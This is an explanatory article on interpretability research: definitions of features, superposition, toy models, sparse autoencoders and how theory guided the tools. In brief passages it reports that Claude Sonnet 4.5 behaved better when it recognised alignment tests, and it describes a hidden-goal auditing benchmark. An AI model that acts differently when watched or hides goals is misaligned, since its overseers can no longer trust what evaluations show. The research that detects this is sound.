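# Conceptual Foundations Research in Neural Network Interpretability and Its Relation to Engineering

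## What interpretability is and what counts as conceptual work

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often billions, which are set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. So the people who build a large language model (a network that produces text, like those behind Claude and Gemini) can read everything it outputs and still not know how it got there. Interpretability researchers study the internal numbers to find out. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wants its interpretability team to catch problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing.

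Much of this research produces something that other people can run on a model. Conceptual foundations work instead produces ideas, such as proposals about what the basic units of a network are or what would show that an explanation is right. A precise definition of this work requires some vocabulary first.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them and passes a new list to the next layer. A unit in a layer, called a neuron, might receive the numbers 6 and 1, multiply the 6 by 0.5 and the 1 by −1, and add the results to get 2. The multipliers are called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The 2 is an activation, one of the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. If the same neuron receives 2 and 3, it gets −2, which many networks would then replace with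 zero.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from one token to another, while its MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks contain the neurons and process each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a list of numbers that passes through the whole model. A neuron with activation *a* and fixed output vector **w** adds *a***w** to the stream.

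Neurons often seem to be polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example, recounted in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents internally, in one neuron or across many, though researchers still dispute the exact definition. One influential hypothesis, superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across a list of activations, such as one activation being twice another.

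### Probes, steering, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To test an image model for dogs, they might record one layer's activations on photos with and without dogs, then fit a weighted sum that is high for the dog photos. A successful probe shows little more than that the information is present. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, points out that a probe can pick out dog heads from a layer that has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but no dog-head detector.

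Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations, or removing one, to change its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for test awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

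A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a standard small example. A language model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" because some attention heads search for an earlier "A" and work with others that attend to the token after it. Researchers call these induction heads.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry will be easier to interpret than a neuron. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used SAEs to study why models make things up, in a project supervised by Google DeepMind researchers. They happened to find some directions that were active only for people or things the model had facts about, and others that were active only for those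 it had no facts about. Steering the model with these directions made it invent answers, or reply "I don't know" to easy questions.

### A definition by product

Conceptual foundations work is research that produces a definition, hypothesis, theorem or standard of evidence about network internals. Engineering-focused work is research that produces a method, monitor, fix or measurement that someone can use on a model. The classification depends on what the finished project makes available to others, not on the researchers' motive or the amount of mathematics.

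Using a lot of mathematics doesn't make work conceptual, because method-building uses a lot of it too. The Jacobian lens, an Anthropic technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, averages Jacobians over many positions in many texts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each internal number changes slightly. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped the activations at each layer into clusters, fitted a separate Jacobian to each cluster and learned weights for combining them. In practice, the weights mostly remove bad clusters. The result is a better lens, with released code, that anyone can use in place of the old one, but it does not settle what a concept in a network is.

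Applying a method is even further from conceptual work. The Sonnet 4.5 audit used a steering vector that came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The people who ran the audit repaired a test even though, according to Google DeepMind, they had a highly incomplete understanding of what was going on in the model.

People more often confuse conceptual work with curiosity-driven work, but curiosity is a motive and can lead to any kind of work. One of Lindsey's projects started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays, and the team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character. By the end they were asking an engineering question, whether keeping the activations high along that direction would make a model harder to trick past its safety training.

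Other exploratory projects end in an empirical finding. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason step by step with its base model and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks. They then had the base model generate the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The result is a discovery about what reasoning training teaches. It is hardly a tool, and it doesn't require revising any definitions.

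So the two categories don't cover the whole field. Much research produces facts about particular models. Google DeepMind distinguishes contributions to "methodology" from contributions to "understanding" and puts such facts under understanding, where conceptual work would presumably have to go as well. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) sorts his lab's questions into adversarial ones (does a model's output match its internal knowledge?), empowerment ones (can people learn from what AI has learned?) and scientific ones. The scientific group, which is similar to DeepMind's "understanding", includes a study that located and edited individual facts inside the language model GPT. The study is an experiment, but Bau hopes that such work will help to say what thinking is, and an answer to that would be conceptual.

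### Hard cases

A **toy model** is a very small network, usually trained on an artificial task so that researchers know in advance what a correct analysis should find. It counts as conceptual work when researchers use it to make a hypothesis precise and show that the hypothesised phenomenon can occur, even though it is neither a definition nor a tool they could use on Claude. If they go on to claim that large models work the same way, they are making an empirical claim and need evidence from large models. Google DeepMind's team is wary of toy models because researchers can easily spend months on quirks of the artificial setting that will not generalise. This concern applies less when a toy model is used only to show that something is possible.

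**A new metric** looks like engineering, since a measurement is something people can use. Take the SAE again. It rewrites a list of activations **x** as

**x̂** = *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

where the **d**'s are dictionary directions and most of the *f*'s are zero. One can measure the error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖², or how much worse the model predicts text when **x̂** takes the place of **x**, and one can count the nonzero *f*'s. Anybody can compute these numbers. But the claim that a lower error at the same count means a better understanding of the network is a standard of evidence, and it needs an argument of its own. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and tracked its progress with numbers of this kind. Looking back, it could not say what a lower but still nonzero error meant. The engineering went ahead of the concept here, and the team thinks its progress was much slower as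 a result than it could have been.

**A benchmark** is a similar case. In one well-known exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to find it. Others can rerun the exercise to compare methods, so the benchmark is an engineering product. Whether finding the goal amounts to understanding the model is a separate question. The teams had access to a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents revealed the training. Google DeepMind's researchers, who admire the work, note that some of the winning solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search".

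Surveys of neurons are the most instructive case, because several appeared in autumn 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert blocks (sub-networks of which the model uses only some for each token) raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. The paper also found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that far outweighs the rest. These results are empirical, but getting them required a conceptual choice about what to count. The paper argues that whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept, so the researchers grouped each neuron's firings by the computation they serve in the network and treated similarity of meaning as secondary.

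Whether a neuron appears to represent one concept or several can depend on whether we look at its inputs or its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron's output to the residual stream has a single effect, which is to promote the word "John". When Shone and Dunlap counted concepts by output, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

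A check of the first survey raised the question of what to count again. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took the 2.9% rise in error as a fixed allowance and measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rises about twentyfold. The larger models are therefore cleaner by share but not by number, and further measurement won't settle which of the two someone trying to understand the model should care about.

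**A theorem about circuits** seems the easiest case to classify. Suppose someone proves that no fast procedure can find the smallest circuit behind every behaviour. That is conceptual work, even though engineers would use it as a reason not to look for such a procedure. If the proof also contains a fast way to find circuits that are nearly the smallest, the paper counts as both conceptual work and engineering.

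The distinction between conceptual work and engineering applies to individual results, and it blurs for many papers and most researchers because they have results of both kinds. Shone and Dunlap split their project along this line. The first part revisits three objections to studying neurons. The second, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), uses the same neurons to detect harmful text. They generally did better than keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

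### Where the idea of foundations came from

The talk of foundations goes back to a group of researchers around Chris Olah, first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. In 2020 they suggested that circuits might serve as an "epistemic foundation" for interpretability. In a May 2023 note, Olah collected that idea and others from across the group's papers, and warned that all of it was extremely speculative.

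Olah argues that it is easy to fool oneself about a network. Researchers who start from a plausible guess and look for support will usually find some, because plenty of computation in a network correlates with any reasonable guess. He gives the dog-head probe as an example. He proposed starting with individual features and the weights between them, because a claim about a small enough circuit can be checked by mathematical reasoning, though such claims cover very little of what a model does. Olah did not expect researchers to stay at that level. Mathematicians seldom work from axioms and programmers seldom write machine instructions, but both can return to the lower level when they need to check a claim.

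He then listed what might be built on such a base. Features might come in families, such as neurons for "token X in language Y", which would make even millions of them manageable. Networks might have larger structures comparable to organs in a body. If the same features appeared in many models, work on one model would carry over to others. Small circuits might also explain large-scale facts about training. His example was that induction heads, as they form, can leave a visible bump in the curve that tracks a model's error. The most distant goal was to support statements like "a model will never lie", which concern the worst case rather than the average. Olah thought that a complete list of a model's features might give researchers a way to reason about everything the model could do.

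The foundation Olah had in mind was mostly a set of well-understood circuits, which is a body of empirical results and so not quite conceptual foundations work. The conceptual part was the problem of superposition, which stood in the way of building that foundation, and the question of what the right units are. He also held that such a young field does better when researchers follow their own taste than when they reason backwards from safety goals.

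*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by many researchers from companies and universities, sorts the field's problems into three groups. The first covers methods and foundations, including how to break a network into parts, describe what the parts do and check the descriptions. The second covers applications, such as monitoring and controlling models, and the third covers socio-technical problems, such as governance. The review treats the field's conceptual foundations as not yet established. Grouping foundations with methods makes sense for people who build sparse autoencoders (SAEs), since they run into problems with the tool and with the idea of a feature at the same time. The drawback is that the same group includes both a faster SAE, which an auditor could use immediately, and a definition of "feature", which an auditor could not.

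Researchers also disagree about what "mechanistic" in the review's title means. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses of the word. The strict one covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any research that looks at the internals. The word can also refer to the work of one particular community, or to all interpretability research. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set circuit analysis apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an image model's output. When his group turned to language models in 2021, academics in natural language processing had been studying the internals of such models for years, and some were annoyed to see their methods and findings rediscovered on internet forums. The label is therefore a weak guide to what a piece of research contains, and it doesn't indicate whether the research is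 conceptual.

### Paying for theory while models need checking

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Three days later, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier.

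Ideas can still interest powerful people. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. But a company that needs to check a model this month can use a probe or a steering vector straight away, and it cannot run a definition. Why should anyone pay for work that yields no tool?

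## What a feature is, and the superposition hypothesis

One reason to fund conceptual research is that people who build interpretability tools have to decide what the tools should look for. The clearest example is the superposition hypothesis, which researchers at Anthropic made precise in 2022. About a year later, engineers were building sparse autoencoders based on it. The hypothesis is about features, but researchers have never agreed on what a feature is.

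### Four definitions of a feature

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) started from examples that they wanted the word "feature" to cover. Some neurons in image models respond to curves and others to dog snouts, and the vectors that language models use for words seem to have a direction for gender. Defining a feature as any function of the input would be too broad, because "cat plus car" would then be as much a feature as "cat", though it looks more like a mixture of two features.

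Defining a feature as a human concept would exclude anything a network has learned that people haven't discovered. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. It is also easy to pick the wrong human concept. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that linear probes for white and black discs were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. Both pairs make sense to a human player, but only the second matches how the network represents the board.

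Many engineers treat a feature as a direction in activation space. This definition doesn't require anyone to understand the feature, but it makes every vector a feature, including the one for "cat plus car". Looking at which inputs activate a direction doesn't settle whether it is a feature either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found coherent patterns in the inputs that most strongly activated random directions about as often as it did for neurons.

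Elhage and colleagues used another definition, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This excludes "cat plus car" and allows for features that nobody understands. They admit that the definition is slightly circular. It also assumes that networks with enough neurons will separate their features, which doesn't always happen. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that in small networks with at least as many neurons as features, some neurons still responded to several features, because the random starting weights had put those features on the same neuron and they stayed there during training.

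A fourth definition comes from data compression. It defines features as the entries in the codebook of patterns that lets us transmit a network's activations in as few bits as possible. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey's *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) looks at SAEs this way. The problem with this definition is that common combinations get their own entries. If nearly every triangle in the data is red, a codebook with an entry for "red triangle" gives a shorter description than one that lists colour and shape separately, even if later layers use colour and shape for different purposes.

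Elhage and colleagues thought it important not to commit to a definition of "feature" too early. That was reasonable because they could choose the features in their paper. An engineer working with a real model has a harder problem, because a probe is trained to detect a human concept while an SAE returns directions, and there is no guarantee that those directions match the concept.

### The linear representation hypothesis

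Superposition presupposes a simpler idea, the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the activations at a layer are approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

**h** ≈ *f*₁**w**₁ + *f*₂**w**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**w**ₙ

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w**ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly the input has that feature. The *f*'s can depend on the input in complicated ways; for example, it might take many layers to work out that a text is sarcastic. Only the last step, from the *f*'s to **h**, has to be linear. A good reason to expect this format is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction.

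People use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for claims of different strength. The strong version is that all of a network's features are directions, which one counterexample would refute. The weak version is that only some are, and Lee and colleagues point out that nothing could refute this, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. They propose that anyone making the claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights *W* and constants *b* exist for which *W***h** + *b* predicts the feature's value with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether the network uses that representation is a separate claim, which one tests by changing the representation and checking that the output changes to match.

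Whether a relation is represented linearly can vary within a single model. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B represent the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but they found no linear representation of the relation between a company and its chief executive. The difference seems to depend on how often the pair appears together in the training text.

Lee and colleagues also found that a large share of the papers that mention the hypothesis use it only to justify a linear tool, often at a layer that the main theorems do not cover. Those theorems, which explain why linear representations should arise, apply to a model's final layer, but probes and steering vectors tend to work best in the middle layers.

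### Circles and curves

Some features cannot be represented by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. The researchers found these circles by grouping SAE dictionary entries with similar directions and examining the shape each group formed.

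The researchers needed a test for whether a circle is a single two-dimensional feature or just two ordinary features, a horizontal coordinate and a vertical one. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. A place on a map is reducible, because latitude and longitude are roughly independent. "Breed of dog" is reducible too, because a poodle is not also a beagle. A circle is irreducible, because the coordinates of a point on it are neither independent nor mutually exclusive. Real activations never satisfy this definition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 came to it. The circles for days, months and years all ranked in the top 30.

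They then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. They replaced the activation's position on the circle with the position for a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with the one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts right, so a model can represent days in a circle without being able to do arithmetic with that representation.

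Circular features are only a minor problem for the linear representation hypothesis, as Engels and colleagues themselves say. A circle lies in a plane, so the formula above still holds if we let a feature occupy a plane instead of a line. Only the assumption of one direction per feature fails. Shi and colleagues add that even this failure is contested, since several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer could also produce a circle. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more serious exception in the gated recurrent unit, an older type of network, which stores the position of a token in concentric layers, like an onion.

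A researcher could easily miss such structure, as an Anthropic study of a counting task shows. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives text only as tokens, so it has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. A linear probe predicts this count with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. A researcher who saw only this result could reasonably conclude that the model has a "character count" direction.

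The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would waste space, while putting them all on a single line would make them too hard to tell apart. Attention heads rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, so that the two match when a certain number of characters remain. The researchers could move the predicted line break by changing the activations only within those six dimensions.

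A sparse dictionary instead represents character count with ten features, each active over a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. Gurnee and colleagues regard both the dictionary and the curve as correct descriptions. The team found the dictionary features first, and had made little progress without them because its early probes targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. But the curve makes the computation much easier to follow, and they call the extra pieces in the dictionary version a "complexity tax". Avoiding this added complexity takes researchers a lot of time, and is straightforward only when they already know which variable to look for.

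It is also unclear how common such curves are. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in three open models on four other tasks, including bracket depth and indentation. They found similar curves when the model could compute the quantity from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions, or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

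### How the toy model works

Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A network could use those directions for features if it could tolerate some interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

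To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues needed a network whose features they knew in advance, so they invented the features. In their experiment, each input **x** is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Real features seem to be sparse as well: most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. The network has to squeeze the *n* numbers into a shorter list **h** of *m* numbers and then recover them:

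**h** = *W***x**

**x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**)

*W* is a table of weights whose column *W*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*. *W*ᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network reads a feature back along the direction in which it stored it. The biases **b** are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and **b** to reduce the loss

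*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

summed over all inputs and features. The importance *I*ᵢ says how much an error on feature *i* counts.

When only feature *i* is active, with the value 1, the output for another feature *j* should be zero, but it is ReLU(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ). Without the ReLU, any overlap between the two directions would cause an error, and the network could do no better than keep the *m* most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error because the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a slightly negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap. Errors return when several features are active at once, which happens less often the sparser the features are.

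The trained networks behaved accordingly. Elhage and colleagues gave one of them five features of different importance and only two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two antipodal pairs (pairs of opposite directions). At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap by about 0.31, and the network needs negative biases to suppress the resulting interference. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81, and the ReLU removes this negative interference.

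These arrangements also appeared in bigger networks. The researchers defined the share of a dimension that a feature gets as

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a member of an antipodal pair 1/2 and a corner of a pentagon 2/5. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions instead of spreading out evenly. The changes between arrangements can be abrupt. When the researchers made one of five pentagon features about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and rearranged the other four into two pairs.

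Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was too elegant to occur outside their toy model, and they said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and a single dimension, can be worked out by hand. Each feature is active with probability *p* = 1 − *S*, and when active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

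One option is to share the dimension by using opposite directions, *W* = [1, −1], with no bias. The network then stores *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and outputs ReLU(*h*) for the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) for the second. If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is zero, *h* is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0.3, *h* is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both are off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability *p*². The average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6, and both outputs have this squared error, so the expected total is *p*² × 2 × 1/6 = *p*²/3.

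The other option is to store the first feature perfectly and always output the mean of the second, which is *p*/2. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, which is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, because its average square is *p*/3 and the square of its mean is *p*²/4.

Sharing is cheaper when *p*²/3 < *p*/3 − *p*²/4, that is, when *p* < 4/7.

| *p* | Sharing the dimension | Storing one feature |
|---|---|---|
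| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

At *p* = 0.1, dropping a feature gives about nine times as much loss as sharing. Sharing has the lower loss only because of the ReLU. Without it, each active feature would cause an error in the other's output, and the same opposite directions would give a loss of 2*p*/3, or 0.067 at *p* = 0.1, which is worse than dropping a feature.

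The 4/7 threshold depends on how the active values are distributed and on comparing only these two solutions. Shi and colleagues analyze a version in which features are either on or off and the network outputs zero for a dropped feature, and they get a threshold of 1/2.

In their version, the best linear readout from *h* recovers only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are, while the ReLU readout becomes almost perfect as *p* shrinks. A linear probe may therefore do badly on a feature that *h* represents.

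Superposition was proposed to explain polysemanticity, but the two are often confused. Suppose two features lie exactly on two neurons, and we rotate both directions by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and don't interfere, so the neurons are polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without referring to neurons. Their definition requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Lecomte's networks also developed polysemantic neurons, even though they had enough neurons to give each feature its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real trained model is due to each cause.

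### From superposition to sparse dictionaries

If a layer in Claude stores its features in superposition, an engineer can infer quite a lot about the tool needed to find them.

A tool for finding features in superposition needs a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the main directions in a set of data, returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, and looking at neurons one at a time isn't enough because features needn't line up with neurons. With a larger dictionary, however, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activations as a sum. In the two-feature example, *h* = 0.8 could mean that *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is zero, or that *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0.2. If features are sparse, and so rarely active together, the explanation with the fewest active features is probably the right one.

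Mathematicians had already studied this problem under the name compressed sensing. If at most *k* out of *d* features are active, and the directions are suitable, one can recover them exactly from a number of measurements proportional to *k* log(*d*/*k*). For 50 active features out of a million, that is about 500 measurements, times a constant. Language models have layers with thousands of dimensions, so the superposition hypothesis was at least possible.

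The sparse autoencoder's design follows from these ideas. It has more dictionary entries than the layer has dimensions because the hypothesis implies more features than dimensions. Training penalizes active entries because features are assumed to be sparse, and the autoencoder adds directions together because representations are assumed to be linear. Its ReLU removes interference, as in the toy model. Engineers soon built very large autoencoders, including one with 16 million entries for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet.

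The superposition hypothesis does not fully justify using SAEs, though. The guarantees of compressed sensing apply when the directions are already known, whereas an SAE has to learn them from the activations, and quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations well. Shi and colleagues report that a mathematical analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025) found that SAE training recovers the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. The guarantees also allow a slow procedure that solves a new problem for each input, whereas an SAE computes its features in one pass. Its designers chose this deliberately, because the network's next layer also has only one pass and might not be able to use a feature that takes longer to extract. That argument is plausible, but its proponents did not test it. An SAE will also return a reconstruction whether or not its assumptions hold,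 for example by dividing a curve into ten ranges.

Engineers might well have tried sparse dictionaries on language models without the superposition hypothesis. Neuroscientists had used them on images since the 1990s, and in 2018 Arora and colleagues used one to split the vectors of ambiguous words into their separate senses. But the hypothesis gave engineers a reason to think that the dictionary entries would be the network's own units and not just a convenient summary, which made the method look worth scaling up. It therefore guided what they built, although SAEs have had mixed results since and the neuron surveys of 2026 cast doubt on the premise itself.

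### Computing in superposition

The toy model stores features and reads them back. A real layer also has to compute new features from old ones. For example, it might combine "this is a question" and "it is about Paris" into "this is a question about Paris". Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that learned to output the absolute values of its features with fewer neurons than features. When one neuron raised the wrong output, another lowered it, and the ReLU removed the remaining error.

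In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni and colleagues took on a harder task, in which the network must compute the AND of every pair of on/off features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. They connect each neuron to a random selection of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires only if at least two of them are on. The average output of the neurons connected to both features A and B then indicates whether both are on. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are on at once. This works even when the inputs are themselves in superposition, and the number of neurons needed then grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

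These results apply to very large networks, and the ignored factors can be enormous. In the simpler version, where each feature has its own input, the required width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, that eighth power is about 25 billion.

Computation can also be compressed only so far. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), considered a network design that must be able to compute any list of *d* ANDs, in any order, depending on its weights. There are *d*! orders, so the weights need about *d* log *d* bits to specify one. A network with a fixed number of layers of *m* neurons each has on the order of *m*² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *m* must be at least about √(*d* log *d*). They also constructed a network that comes close to this bound.

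So *m* neurons can store exponentially many features, but in this setting they can compute at most about *m*² new ones, because the limit comes from the weights, not the activations. Hänni's network can use fewer neurons because it always computes the same complete set of pairs, so it doesn't have to specify which pairs to compute. Adler and Shavit take their result as a limit on how much one can shrink a model by pruning it or by training a smaller one to imitate it. That would matter to engineers, but Shi and colleagues caution that one would first have to show that a real model's tasks satisfy the assumptions.

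It is less clear that training finds such solutions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network that was trained on the all-pairs task and learned to read each AND from a dense combination of neurons. But a network whose first layer was frozen at random values developed a similar pattern, and the learned weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor. ANDs can apparently be read from almost any random mixture of features, so a probe that detects "A and B" in a model is poor evidence that the model computes "A and B" for any purpose.

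Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. This looked like computation in superposition. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026), as Shi and colleagues recount, showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the clean task and again got a network that handled half the features. When they changed the loss to punish large errors more heavily, the network learned to share neurons between features, with each feature using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron helping to compute 10 to 12 features. So, at least in this toy model, computation in superposition depends on the loss as well as on sparsity.

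If real models do compute in this way, their weights become harder to read. Overlapping directions create connections between unrelated features, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They see these weights as a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than only on one prompt. The theory affected engineering here too, since Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for working on attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt.

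## Testing the superposition hypothesis through the tools built on it

If neurons are hard to understand because a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should be able to separate those features. Anthropic's researchers tested this in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to about 131,000 dictionary entries on the neurons' activations, and mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

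To compare the entries with neurons, one of the researchers rated samples of both without knowing which was which. The rubric gave points for the rater's confidence in an explanation, how well the activations and the effects on the output agreed with it, and how specific it was. The median dictionary entry scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata notes that a score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

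The researchers also found distinctions in the dictionaries that they hadn't thought of. One entry responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary split base64 among three entries, one of which responded mainly to strings that encode ordinary text.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token. When the researchers held an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. For a few entries like this one, they had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well the text that activated the entry matched its description. They also compared entries with individual neurons. For 82% of the entries,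 no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry, so the dictionary evidently did not just duplicate individual neurons.

The largest dictionary was also far from complete. About 65% of its entries never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them.

### What the scores measured

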